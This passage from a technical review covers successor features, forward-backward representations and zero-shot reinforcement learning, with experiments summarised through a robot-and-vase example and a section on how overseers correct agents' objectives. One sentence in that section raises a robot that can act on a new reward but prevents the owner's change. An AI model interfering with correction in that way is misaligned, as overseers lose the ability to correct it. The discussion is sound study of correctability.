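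The bound can be very loose. In the building, the weights move from (1, 0) to (1, −2), a distance of 2, and $\phi_{\max}$ is $\sqrt{2}$, so the bound is about 57. The robot at S can lose at most 1.8, and it actually loses nothing. Distance between weights is also a crude measure of how much a task has changed, because doubling every weight can move them a long way without changing which policy is best.

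### The experiments of Barreto and colleagues

The main experiment used a continuous version of Four Rooms. The agent had to reach a goal in the farthest room and could pick up objects of three classes on the way. Every 20,000 steps, a new task began and each class got a new random reward between −1 and 1. The agent went through 250 tasks, and at each change it stored its successor features and started a new set.

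Its average return over 30 runs was more than double that of probabilistic policy reuse, a method that also draws on all the policies learned so far. Probabilistic policy reuse earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. The return includes what the agent earned while it was still learning each task, so the experiment measures faster adaptation as well as immediate transfer. The experiment covers only the mildest kind of reward change, because all 250 tasks put different weights on the same four features.

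In one version, the experimenters supplied those features. In others, the agent learned its own from data that Q-learning had collected in the first 20 tasks, and it reached good performance sooner. Barreto and colleagues suggest this is because the learned features are active almost everywhere. The supplied features are zero until the agent touches an object or the goal, so they give the agent little to learn from.

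In a second experiment, an agent controlling a simulated two-jointed arm trained on four target positions and was tested on eight others. Its performance on each training target quickly became nearly optimal, and practice on one target also improved performance on the rest, including the eight test targets. The agent could combine its policies for unfamiliar tasks, given features that already covered the test rewards because they included the distances to all 12 targets.

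### Rewards outside the features

Barreto and colleagues' bound assumes that the features can express the new reward exactly. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards outside the features' span. Di Ventura and colleagues state such a bound, which adds a term proportional to $\|r - \phi^\top w\|$, a measure of how much of the reward the weighted features miss. For the robot without a vase feature, the fitted weight of 0 leaves an error of 1 in each corridor, which more policies or longer training would not reduce.

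The 2018 paper also shows that a designer can use the rewards of training tasks as the features. In the building example, an agent that had trained on both the old reward and the new one could express any other pair of reward values for leaving the corridors, because the old and new rewards are linearly independent. The designer must still choose training rewards that depend on the right variables.

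Di Ventura and colleagues call the need to obtain the features separately "the curse of $\phi$". The objective the designer uses to learn the features determines which rewards the agent can later express, and nothing guarantees that the agent can predict the features' future sums accurately. Learning the features and successor features together is also difficult because, according to the review *Predictive representations* (2024), the targets for the successor features shift whenever the features do. Later methods try to learn suitable features without rewards.

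Even with good features, an agent must still find the weights for a new reward. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) considers an agent that learns about the new reward only by acting, for example through feedback from a user. After each step, the agent fits the weights to the rewards it has received so far. It then picks a policy whose successor features predict either a high reward or a visit to features whose weights are still uncertain.

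On a 9 × 9 grid with nine features and noisy rewards, the agent could follow the best policy after about 100 to 150 steps. It explored only as far as its features required. If a feature covered a whole region, for instance, the agent had no reason to visit the corners. Learning this way is a problem for a robot with a vase feature, because the robot cannot observe the penalty until it has broken a vase.

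### Universal successor features

Even with the right features and weights, a small set of stored policies can miss the best plan. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a traveller arriving in a new city. One place serves the best coffee, with features (1, 0), and another serves the best food, with features (0, 1). Other places serve both, but to find them the traveller first has to explore the area, which subtracts a small amount $\epsilon$ from each feature.

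Suppose the traveller has stored a policy for coffee and a policy for food, and now wants both equally, with weights (0.71, 0.71). Going straight to either specialist is worth 0.71. Exploring and then choosing a place with features (0.71, 0.71) is worth about $1 - 1.4\epsilon$. But generalised policy improvement values exploring as if the traveller will then follow one of the stored policies and choose a specialist. Valued that way, exploring only lowers the total reward, so the traveller never explores.

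Borsa and colleagues' remedy is to train a single network $\psi(s,a,z)$ for a whole range of policies. They identify each policy by the weights $z$ for which it is optimal. For every recorded step, training draws several values of $z$ and reduces the error

$$\phi(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s',a',z) - \psi(s,a,z), \qquad a' = \arg\max_b \psi(s',b,z)^\top z$$

This error doesn't include the reward the agent was pursuing when it recorded the step, so a single step can train the features of many policies, including some the agent has never followed. In the city, a network trained this way soon came close to the best possible return, even though the agent acted only on the coffee and food tasks.

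For a new reward with weights $w$, the agent can set $z = w$ and act directly on the network's output. The distance term in the bound is then zero, but the network may be inaccurate for a policy it was not trained on. The agent can instead use the training policies, for which the network is more reliable, or combine both.

Borsa and colleagues compared these choices in a simulated room with a first-person view. The room contained televisions, balls, hats and balloons, and each training task rewarded picking up one type. The test tasks used new weights, some of them negative, although the agent had never received a negative reward. Without further learning, all the agents did fairly well, and those with successor features did considerably better than those that predicted values directly from the task description.

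Using the training policies worked better than using $z = w$ alone. Adding $z = w$ to the training policies sometimes made the agent worse, especially when it had to avoid some objects, probably because the network's features were inaccurate for the weights of such tasks. A penalty for breaking a vase creates a task of this kind. When Borsa and colleagues drew $z$ from a wider range in training, $z = w$ did almost as well as the training policies, a result based on three runs.

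The universal version also needs less computation for a new reward, since the agent doesn't have to compare every stored policy. But it does not remove the underlying errors. In a small study on Four Rooms, Di Ventura and colleagues found that different zero-shot methods had similar total errors, but the errors came from different sources.

### When the dynamics change

Successor features separate the reward from the dynamics, but each one is a sum over many steps, so a change in one place can make the sums wrong for every state that leads there. Suppose someone blocks the exit from R. A robot that starts its next trips in R will learn that it can no longer reach the goal from there, but its successor features for turning right at S will stay at (0.9, 0) until it makes that turn again. A robot with a one-step model can correct the value of the turn at once by changing the model's prediction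 for R and running its Bellman updates.

Some experiments suggest that people have a similar difficulty. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a test in which participants first see two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a reward. They then see the sequences again from the second stimulus onwards, with one change. In one condition, the rewards are swapped between the sequences. In the other, the third stimuli are swapped along with their rewards. Finally, the participants choose between the two starting points. Someone relying on a successor representation would adapt to the swapped rewards but not to the swapped stimuli, because their representation of each starting point would still predict the old third stimulus. Momennejad and colleagues (2017) found that people adapted better to changes in rewards than to changes in transitions. *Rigid reduced successor representation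 as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites this result as evidence that human behaviour is only partly goal-directed.

Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, treat the dynamics in the same way as the reward. They write the transition probabilities as a weighted sum of known components:

$$P(s'|s,a) = \chi(s,a,s')^\top p$$

In the building, one component could describe an open exit from R and another a blocked one, and the weights $p$ would be their probabilities. The agent learns a matrix $\tau(s,a,z,q)$ for a policy that is optimal for reward weights $z$ and dynamics weights $q$. The policy's value for a new reward $w$ and new dynamics $p$ is $p^\top \tau(s,a,z,q)\, w$.

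This value is exact if $q$ equals $p$ and the agent has learned $\tau$ correctly. Otherwise, the formula applies the new dynamics to the first step and the old dynamics to all later ones. With $q$ set for an open exit, the robot at S would still overlook the blockage, because the blockage lies one step beyond the turn. Nikulski and colleagues' bound on the loss therefore grows with the difference between the old and new dynamics. The bound stays small only if every stored policy comes from similar dynamics, because any stored policy can determine the action if the agent overestimates its value.

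They tested the method on a 3 × 4 grid in which the agent sometimes slips sideways. They trained their robust agent and one with universal successor features on the same four combinations of slipperiness and cost per step. They then tested both on 620 combinations, giving each agent the correct weights for whatever it could represent. Over five runs, the robust agent chose the best action in 93.6% of states on average, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features. Its average error in action values was about half as large, at 0.063 against 0.131.

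A version of the robust agent trained on different dynamics but a single step cost chose the best action in 91.3% of states, despite a value error of 0.263. Most of the gain in choosing actions on this grid seems to come from representing the dynamics. The grid is tiny, and the experimenters supplied both the dynamics components and the reward features. For the robot to cope with a blocked corridor, a designer would have to include that possibility among the components.

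## Forward-backward representations and other methods trained without rewards

A robot with successor features can respond to a penalty for broken vases only if a designer or a separate training method has given it a feature for broken vases. Forward-backward representations remove this step. They predict which states the agent will visit, and training finds the features that best summarise those predictions. Training uses recorded states and actions without reward labels.

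### The successor measure

Dayan's successor representation has an entry for every state. This is no use when the states are camera images or joint angles, because the robot may never meet exactly the same state twice. The successor measure counts visits to sets of states instead. If the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$, the measure of a set $X$ is

$$M^\pi(s,a,X) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t \in X \mid s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a,\, \pi)$$

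$X$ might contain every state in which the robot is in the left-hand corridor. As with Dayan's table, the agent combines the measure with the rewards to get the value of an action. But each measure is specific to one policy, and a new reward usually requires a new policy, so the agent needs the measures of many policies and a quick way to choose among them.

### How the factorisation works

A forward-backward representation approximates all these measures with two neural networks:

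$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

Here $\rho(s')$ is the share of the stored data in state $s'$. The forward part $F$ describes where the robot will go after taking $a$ in $s$, and the backward part $B$ describes a state it might reach. Each is a list of $d$ numbers. So is the task vector $z$, which selects a policy:

$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

When the owner supplies a reward $r$, the agent averages $B$ times the reward over stored states:

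$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[r(s)\,B(s)\big]$$

Substituting the factorised measure into the formula for an action's value turns the sum over future states into $F(s,a,z)^\top \sum_{s'} \rho(s')B(s')r(s')$, which is $F(s,a,z)^\top z_r$. If the agent sets $z = z_r$, then $F(s,a,z)^\top z$ is the value of each action under the agent's policy, which already takes the action with the highest value. A policy that can't be improved by switching to a higher-valued action is optimal, so an exact factorisation would give the best policy for any reward.

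In the building, suppose half the stored states are S, a quarter are L and a quarter are R, and let $B$ be (1, 0, 0) for S, (0, 1, 0) for L and (0, 0, 1) for R. Turning left gives 1 expected visit to S, 0.9 to L and 0 to R. Dividing each by that state's share of the data gives $F = (2, 3.6, 0)$ for "left", and the same calculation gives $(2, 0, 3.6)$ for "right". The new reward is −1 in L and 1 in R, so $z_r = (0, -0.25, 0.25)$. Turning left scores −0.9 and turning right scores 0.9, so the robot turns right.

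### Training without reward labels

Each training update draws a random $z$, a recorded step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, and an unrelated stored state $s'$. Write $m_z(s,a,s')$ for the product $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$, which estimates the visits to $s'$ relative to its share of the data. The update adjusts $F$ and $B$ to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(m_z(s_t,a_t,s') - \gamma\,\bar m_z(s_{t+1},a',s')\big)^2\Big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[m_z(s_t,a_t,s_t)\big]$$

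where $a'$ is the action that $\pi_z$ takes in $s_{t+1}$. The bar marks an estimate from slowly updated copies of the networks, which serves as the target. The squared term is a Bellman update for visits: the expected visits to $s'$ from now on should equal the discounted visits from the next state on. The last term adds the visit the robot is making at the moment. Touati and colleagues start counting one step later, so their last term contains $m_z(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. An extra loss keeps the average of $BB^\top$ close to the identity matrix, because otherwise the networks could double $F$ and halve $B$ without changing anything. When the actions are continuous, a further network learns to approximate the best one.

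Setting both networks to zero doesn't minimise this loss, so the features can't collapse. The loss also penalises merging the two corridors, even if no reward distinguishes them. If L and R had the same $B$, the model would have to predict, after either turn, visits to both in proportion to their shares of the data, which is wrong.

Di Ventura and colleagues nonetheless call the method "pseudo reward-free", because each $z$ stands for an invented reward, $B(s)^\top z$, and the agent learns the policy that maximises it. Once the reward is known, forward-backward representations go straight from $z_r$ to a policy, however many policies the network contains. Di Ventura and colleagues call this instant extraction. A method that learns only about policies, such as successor features with a stored set, has to search through its policies at that point. The functional reward encodings of Frans and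 colleagues also allow instant extraction, but they learn each reward's values directly instead of building them from predicted visits.

One-step FB (2026) seems to avoid the trade-off. It learns the successor measure of only the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once for each new reward. It doesn't need invented rewards or a search, but a single improvement isn't guaranteed to produce the best policy.

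### What a finite dimension discards

The designer doesn't choose the features by hand, but still chooses their number, $d$. In a continuous environment, an exact factorisation would need infinitely many features. With only $d$ of them, the policies are guaranteed to be optimal only for rewards in the span of $B$, which is the same kind of limit that successor features have. However, the designer can raise $d$ without having to think of new features.

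A model with few dimensions does best to keep lasting differences between states. Suppose the effect of a difference on where the agent goes later shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ at each step. Its total effect on discounted visits is then roughly $1 + \gamma\lambda + \gamma^2\lambda^2 + \cdots = 1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about 50 for $\lambda = 0.99$ and about 2 for $\lambda = 0.5$. By this reasoning, a vase that stays broken should be easier to represent than a brief collision that leaves no trace. Touati and colleagues use a related argument to explain why it makes sense to compress long-run visits but not single steps. In a physical system, the next state is nearly the same as the present one, so a compressed one-step model loses almost everything.

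A few features can be enough for many goals. Touati and colleagues point out that on a ring of $n$ cells, the two features $\cos(2\pi s/n)$ and $\sin(2\pi s/n)$ are enough to reach any cell. If the goal is cell $g$, the task vector combines the features into the reward $\cos(2\pi(s-g)/n)$, which is highest at $g$ and falls off on both sides. This reward has the same best policy as the true reward, though the two differ.

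The approximation can go wrong when the owner adds a penalty. Suppose the ring has 10 cells, the robot can also stand still, and the owner gives a reward of 1 in cell 0 and −1 in cell 1, which contains a vase. With the same two features, the approximate reward is proportional to $\cos(2\pi s/10) - \cos(2\pi(s-1)/10)$. This expression is 0.19 at cell 0 and peaks at 0.62 at cell 8. The robot therefore avoids the vase but stops two cells short of its goal and earns no reward. More features would make the approximation more accurate and lead the robot to stop at cell 0 again.

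Designers can also build in assumptions through their choice of inputs. In an earlier experiment, Touati and Ollivier gave $F$ the camera image but $B$ only the agent's horizontal and vertical position. This makes learning easier and covers every reward that depends only on position, including non-linear ones. But it leaves out other facts, such as whether a vase in a given place is broken.

### The 2022 benchmark

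Before 2022, researchers had tested forward-backward representations only on reaching goals in a few environments. Touati and colleagues compared the method with ten versions of successor features, each of which learned or generated its features differently. The 13 tasks covered four environments: a maze with 20 goals, and three simulated bodies (walker, cheetah and quadruped) with tasks such as standing, running, flipping or jumping. All the agents learned from data that three exploration methods had collected without a task. Most used 50 features, or 100 in the maze. The agents then received 10,000 labelled states for each task, except in the maze, where they received the goal.

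The baseline was TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained separately for each task on the same recordings with reward labels. Averaged over all tasks and recordings, forward-backward representations reached 81% of TD3's score, and 85% on the best recordings. Second, at 74%, were successor features that change little between neighbouring states, like the sine and cosine on the ring. No other method did consistently well. In the maze, features trained to reconstruct the state or predict the next one failed completely, probably because the position already described the state well and training left it nearly unchanged. A weighted sum of two coordinates can reward going north-east but not stopping at a particular point.

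These percentages are a weak measure of data coverage, because poor recordings also lower TD3's performance. On one set of recordings, TD3 did badly on every quadruped task. All the environments were also deterministic, so the results may not carry over to stochastic ones.

### Learning the features and predictions together

Later work has kept the general design and changed how the features are learned or used. TD-JEPA, which Bagatella and colleagues developed, goes back to successor features but trains them together with the basic features. Di Ventura and colleagues write its loss as

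$$\big\| T(\phi(s),a,z) - \bar\phi(s') - \gamma\,\bar T(\bar\phi(s'),a',z) \big\|^2$$

where $\phi$ turns a state into features, $T$ predicts their discounted future sum, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that policy $z$ takes there. Because $\phi$ appears both in the prediction and in its target, one objective trains both parts. But the formula on its own is zero if every feature is zero, and it allows L and R to share a code, so training needs some further term to keep states apart.

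Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, ran TD-JEPA, forward-backward representations (FB) and their own method, ZOL, on 16 tasks. These are the average returns for each body:

| Body | FB | TD-JEPA | ZOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 809 | 768 | 822 |
| Cheetah | 459 | 536 | 513 |
| Quadruped | 441 | 553 | 480 |
| Point in a maze | 662 | 357 | 695 |
| All tasks | 592.5 | 553.2 | 627.2 |

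TD-JEPA comes last of the three methods overall only because of its maze scores. On the other 12 tasks, it has the highest average. A competing method's developers ran TD-JEPA, so its maze scores may partly reflect the settings they used.

Adding dimensions can reduce one source of error while increasing another. Di Ventura and colleagues calculated each source of error exactly on a version of Four Rooms with 104 states. As $d$ grew, the error from factorising the measure fell, but the networks' errors in learning $F$ and $B$ grew. The same networks have to serve every task vector $z$, which is harder when $z$ has more dimensions. Successor features stored separately for each policy had much smaller learning errors.

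Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026), in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, suspect that a single factorisation for the whole environment is too restrictive. In their view it may be accurate over short distances and get worse over long ones. Their agent therefore picks an intermediate state $w$, heads for it with policy $\pi_w$, and then switches to a policy $\pi$ for the task. They prove that the value of this plan follows from ordinary successor measures:

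$$V^{\pi_w}(s) + \frac{M^{\pi_w}(s,w)}{M^{\pi_w}(w,w)}\big(V^{\pi}(w) - V^{\pi_w}(w)\big)$$

The fraction is the expected discount on arrival at $w$. If the robot always gets there in ten steps, the fraction is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. The rest of the formula replaces what $\pi_w$ would have earned after reaching $w$ with what $\pi$ earns from that point. Stojanovic and Proutiere report better results than non-hierarchical methods, both for reaching goals and for more general rewards.

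### Finding the right task vector

A trained agent can contain a good policy for the new reward and still pick another, because the average that defines $z_r$ gives most weight to the states most common in the data. Asadulaev and colleagues show this effect on a ring-shaped surface where most recorded states lie near the inner edge. They gave the agent rewards in the shape of a square, two circles and a cross. The standard average produced blurred versions that fitted the inner region, while their correction recovered the shapes much more sharply.

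ZOL starts from the standard $z_r$ and improves it without retraining the networks. For a candidate $z$, it estimates how much more often the policy would visit each stored state than the data do:

$$w_z(s,a) \approx (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,a_0}\big[F(s_0,a_0,z)\big]^\top B(s,a)$$

In this version, $B$ also takes the action as an input, and the expectation is over starting states and actions. ZOL estimates the policy's return by reweighting the labelled rewards with $w_z$, and adjusts $z$ by gradient ascent to raise that estimate. Penalties keep the weights from becoming extreme and $z$ from moving too far from its starting point.

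The overall gain in the table is about 6%. The paper reports 10% because it averages the percentage gains on each task, and a 52% gain on one task with a low original score raises that average a lot. On OGBench, a harder set of maze and object-handling tasks, average success rose only from 0.45 to 0.47, and success fell in three of the eight environments.

The inference step can't fully explain the blurred shapes, although Asadulaev and colleagues blame it and not the representation. If the reward is exactly $B(s)^\top w$ and the average of $BB^\top$ is the identity, the standard formula gives $\mathbb{E}[BB^\top]w = w$, however uneven the data are. Uneven data distort the task vector only if the reward lies outside the span of $B$ or training hasn't normalised $B$ properly. So the limited dimension creates the error, and the data determine which states it affects. ZOL can move the error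 to states that matter less for the task, but it still doesn't account for states missing from the recordings.

Having too few labels causes a separate error. Suppose every reward is 1 or −1 and $B$ has 50 normalised features. Then $z_r$ has length at most 1, and an average over $N$ randomly chosen labelled states misses it by about $\sqrt{50/N}$. The error is about 0.07 with the 10,000 labels of the 2022 benchmark, but more than 1.2 with 32 labels, which makes the estimate mostly noise. Regression makes better use of the labels, and can recover $z_r$ from 50 well-chosen states if the labels are exact and the reward is in the span of $B$.

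The problem is harder when the agent has to discover the rewards by acting. Bagot and colleagues' agent, which uses successor features, handles this by choosing at each step the task vector

$$z_t = \arg\max_z\; \psi(s_t,z)^\top \hat z_t + \sqrt{\beta_t\;\psi(s_t,z)^\top V_t^{-1}\psi(s_t,z)}$$

where $\hat z_t$ is its current estimate of the reward weights and $V_t$ records how much it has seen of each feature. The square root is large for policies that lead to unfamiliar features, and $\beta_t$ sets how much this counts. Forward-backward representations could use the same rule, since $F$ consists of successor features for a rescaled $B$. In their experiment, Bagot and colleagues kept $\beta_t$ at 1 for 50 steps and lowered it to 0 by step 150, after some tuning. The 100 to 150 steps that the agent took to find the best policy therefore partly reflect this schedule. The grid has only 81 cells,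 so labelling each of them once would have taken fewer rewards.

### Several environments at once

The agents described so far trained and acted in one environment. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests agents across several. In its ColorGrid test, the agent looks for the most rewarding cell of a grid, and each environment arranges the cells differently. Agents trained without rewards adapted to new rewards in one fixed layout but failed once the training data included several layouts. An agent that can't tell which layout it is in learns a compromise between policies, which may not suit any of the layouts.

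The effect was milder for a simulated humanoid that had to copy recorded human movements. An agent trained under normal conditions had an average joint-position error of 117.2. Training under varied wind and gravity raised the error to 132.7, and adding a network that inferred the conditions from recent experience lowered it to 121.5. Varied training did help under conditions outside the training range, where it reduced the error from 194.7 to 151.6, and the added network reduced it further to 145.9.

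Grigsby and colleagues build this kind of network into an agent called MetaBFM, whose zero-shot part is TD-JEPA. They also train the agent on some ordinary rewards and on a bonus for exploring. Two settings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, control the mixture. The policy learns to maximise

$$(1-\alpha)\,\psi(s,a,z)^\top z + \alpha\,Q_R(s,a)$$

where $Q_R$ is the value of a reward that gives weight $\beta$ to the training task and $1-\beta$ to exploration. With $\alpha = 0$ the agent follows a task vector, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it acts like an agent trained on labelled tasks. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ it explores. An engineer can change these settings after training.

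The task vector helps when the training rewards are narrow. Grigsby and colleagues trained a walker with 10,000 variations in its body and the ground, but rewarded it only for walking forwards. They then rewarded it for walking backwards, crouching, or walking in a crouch. The agent trained only on the labelled reward failed to follow the new ones, while MetaBFM with $\alpha = 0$ kept improving well beyond the two episodes it had per task in training. On forward walking, however, setting $\alpha = 0$ was noticeably worse than following the reward directly.

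On Meta-World, MetaBFM learned 45 robot-arm tasks about as well as an agent trained only on labelled rewards, starting from recordings that such an agent made during several days of training. It failed on the five held-out manipulation tasks, both when it followed the reward directly and when it inferred a task vector. But when Grigsby and colleagues introduced a simple reward for reaching a hidden target, the agent with $\alpha = 0$ adapted to it in all 50 environments, including the five where it had failed. Agents with other settings stayed near chance.

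The targets came from states that exploring agents had already visited, so the agent needed no unfamiliar behaviour to earn the new reward. Poor data coverage is therefore a likely cause of the failures, since a held-out task may need a sequence of grasps and pushes that the recordings don't contain. But the failures could also arise because the agent's features can't express manipulation rewards, which are more complicated than the distance to a target.

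## Whether a model can serve corrections and new objectives from overseers

In the example of the building with the vase, the owner is an overseer, someone who evaluates an agent and may correct it or change its objective. When the owner adds a penalty for broken vases, the robot may be unable to act on the new reward, depending on what its model contains and how it plans with that model. The correction can also fail if the robot is able to act on the new reward but prevents the change. Whether it does this depends on whether its current objective gives it a reason to interfere with the owner.

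### What a usable correction requires

The robot can act on the penalty only if its model represents whether the vase is broken, predicts which turn breaks it, and lets the robot find a policy that avoids breaking it. Each kind of agent meets these requirements under different conditions.

| What the agent learned | Represents the broken vase | Predicts which turn breaks it | Finds a policy that avoids it |
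|---|---|---|---|
| Value-equivalent model, one reward | By luck | By luck | If the planner also drops its old values and policy |
| Model that predicts observations | If the vase affects the images enough | If the recordings include both turns | After relabelling old data and replanning |
| Model or policy for many rewards | If some training reward depended on it | If the recordings include both turns | If training covered similar rewards |
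| Successor features | If there is a vase feature | For the policies it has learned | If those policies include a good one |
| Forward-backward representation | If its limited features keep the difference | For the policies it has learned | At once, if its features can express the penalty |

These failures all look the same from the outside because the robot keeps breaking vases, but their remedies differ, so the owner has to test the parts separately. The owner can start by training a small classifier to tell from the latent state whether the vase is broken. If no classifier can do this, no reward will help until an engineer retrains the encoder. If one can, the owner should repeat the test on the states that the model predicts after each turn. A model can encode a fact about the present but lose it in predictions a few steps ahead, as MuZero did with the character's position in the game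 Chaser. If the predictions are accurate and the robot still turns left, the fault is in the planner or in the reward it received. One correct turn is weak evidence that the model is accurate, because even a badly wrong model can favour the right corridor.

### Four ways to deliver the correction

A reward written as a formula is the most exact form of correction and takes the least human effort. It works directly only if the model predicts the variables in the formula. Labelled states avoid this problem if some of them show the outcome to be corrected, such as a broken vase.

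An owner who can't say how bad a broken vase is may still be able to compare two recorded trips. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. If $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of trip $\tau$, a person prefers trip $\tau^1$ to trip $\tau^0$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\tau^1) - r(\tau^0))}}$$

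With the penalty, a trip through R is worth 1 and a trip through L is worth −1, so the owner should choose R in 88% of comparisons. If the penalty were twice as large, the owner should choose R in 98%. The size of the penalty therefore has to be inferred from how often the owner hesitates or errs. If the owner always chooses R, the answers show only that the penalty is large, and the estimate would grow without limit if the method didn't cap it. Preferences also can't make up for a missing feature. If both trips have the same features, the predicted probability is 50% whatever the weights and however many comparisons the owner answers.

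The reason for a correction is hardest to infer from a demonstration. Both turns were equally good under the old reward, so an owner who steers the robot right once may have had no preference. An owner choosing at random would steer right ten times in a row only once in 1,024 tries, so ten right turns would suggest that the owner prefers R. They would not show whether the reason is the vase, the carpet or the view. The robot could copy the turn without any world model, but copying would not teach it to protect a vase in another building.

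### Exploring first and asking afterwards

All four channels take less of the overseer's time if the agent has already learned its dynamics. Zhan and colleagues work out how much less for preferences. Their agent first explores and learns a model without any reward. It then looks for pairs of policies whose predicted features differ most in directions that earlier pairs have not covered, runs them, and stores the resulting trips. Only then does a person compare the trips. The agent fits reward weights to the answers and plans with them. To come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy, the number of comparisons it needs grows as

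$$\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ measures how hard it is to infer rewards from choices. The number of states does not appear. A larger building takes longer to explore, but the owner has no more questions to answer. An earlier method, which alternated between exploring and asking, needed as many human answers as trips, and its requirement grew with the square of the number of states.

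The guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the designer already knows, including one for the vase. The factor $\kappa$ can also be very large, because it grows exponentially with the largest total reward a trip can earn. Raising that maximum from 1 to 3 multiplies $\kappa^2$ by about 1,800. When one trip is far better than another, people nearly always choose it, so each answer gives little information about how much better it is. Zhan and colleagues lessen this problem with a version in which people compare single actions. The person then has to judge how each action would turn out if the agent acted perfectly afterwards, which may be harder than comparing two finished trips.

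*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) follows the same order, with a human teacher who answers questions about the region the agent has explored. The questions are limited to that region, so the teacher will not be asked about vases if the robot has never been near one.

### Asking about imagined behaviour

A robot that has to break a vase before the owner can object to it has learned too late. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid this by letting the agent ask about behaviour that it has only imagined. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model of the environment on recorded behaviour, without the user. It then invents a trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

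$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the model, $\lambda$ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be, and $J$ measures how useful the user's answer would be. There are four versions of $J$. One favours trajectories on which several reward predictors disagree, and another favours trajectories unlike any the user has labelled. The remaining two look for the highest and the lowest predicted reward. High predictions expose behaviour that the predictor wrongly rates as good, and low ones supply examples of danger. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, the predictors retrain, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. The agent then plans with the model and the learned reward.

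In a navigation task, the agent started in one corner of a square during training and in the opposite corner, next to a trap, during testing. ReQueST's reward predictor recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that had asked users only about real trips from the training corner had rarely seen the trap, and they failed 75% of the time. This is good evidence for ReQueST's choice of questions. However, the task didn't test learned dynamics, because the experimenters had written the dynamics by hand, and each question could place the agent anywhere in the square, even somewhere it could not have reached in one step. In a car-racing game, ReQueST learned its model from images and still outperformed agents that asked about real drives. Simulated users answered all the questions in both tasks.

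Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the method with real people. The agent had to collect three apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the dynamics model, which predicts camera images. Two rounds of feedback then took 10 hours. In each, a contractor watched clips generated by the model and drew a curve showing how good each moment was. The trained agent collected two apples on average, compared with one for random movement. A model-free agent collected all three, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning.

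If the same dynamics model served a second objective, people would spend 10 hours on that objective instead of 170. Reddy and colleagues expected such reuse for any number of later tasks, but neither experiment tested a model on a second objective.

The form of the feedback mattered too. When contractors gave only labels such as "good" and "unsafe", the agent barely managed to eat one apple, because only about 10 of the first 500 imagined clips showed an apple being eaten. The curves gave information about every moment, but they rewarded closeness to an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand beside one forever. The researchers therefore had to add a bonus in code for making the apple disappear.

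Rahtz and colleagues also removed every fall from the exploration data, and the agent remained about as safe. People had marked the states near the edge as bad, so the agent kept away from a danger that was absent from its model's training data. Marking nearby states would not help with a porcelain cup held over a stone floor, because the cup goes straight from safe to broken.

ReQueST needs a model that can produce something a person can judge. A model like MuZero's does not produce images, and a decoder added afterwards cannot restore a vase that the latent states omit. Accurate labels also do not correct errors in the model's dynamics. If the model swaps the corridors, the owner will see an empty corridor in the clip for "left" and rightly call it safe, but actually turning left will still break the vase.

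More recent agents, such as those in Rupf et al. (2025) and Bagot et al. (2026), also learn behaviour before the reward. But they discover the reward by acting, so they lack ReQueST's main advantage.

### Does preparing for many objectives require a model?

An overseer wants some assurance that a capable agent has kept what a later correction will need. One argument that it has comes from a theorem about regulators, which are systems that control other systems. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the theorem defines a model so loosely that the definition covers systems that use no internal model.

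Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, had already made a similar criticism, pointing out that a regulator that receives the system's state and simply passes it on would count as a model. The post proves a different result, in which information arrives twice. The system first receives data $X$ about the world and has to decide what to store, in a memory $M$. Later it receives $Y$, which determines the objective, and it has to act on $M$ and $Y$ alone. The theorem has four main assumptions:

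- The system makes the best possible decision for every objective.
- It receives $X$ before $Y$, and cannot look at $X$ again.
- It stores as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
- The objectives are varied enough. Whenever two sets of data justify different beliefs about the world, at least one objective calls for different behaviour.

Then $M$ contains exactly the information in $P(S|X)$, the probabilities that the data justify for each possible state $S$ of the world. The proof compares two sets of data. If they justify the same beliefs, the best response to every objective is the same, so storing a difference between them would waste memory. If they justify different beliefs, some objective requires different behaviour, which the system can't produce unless its memory also differs. For simplicity, Wentworth also assumes that there is only one best way to behave,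 though he argues that the conclusion doesn't depend on this.

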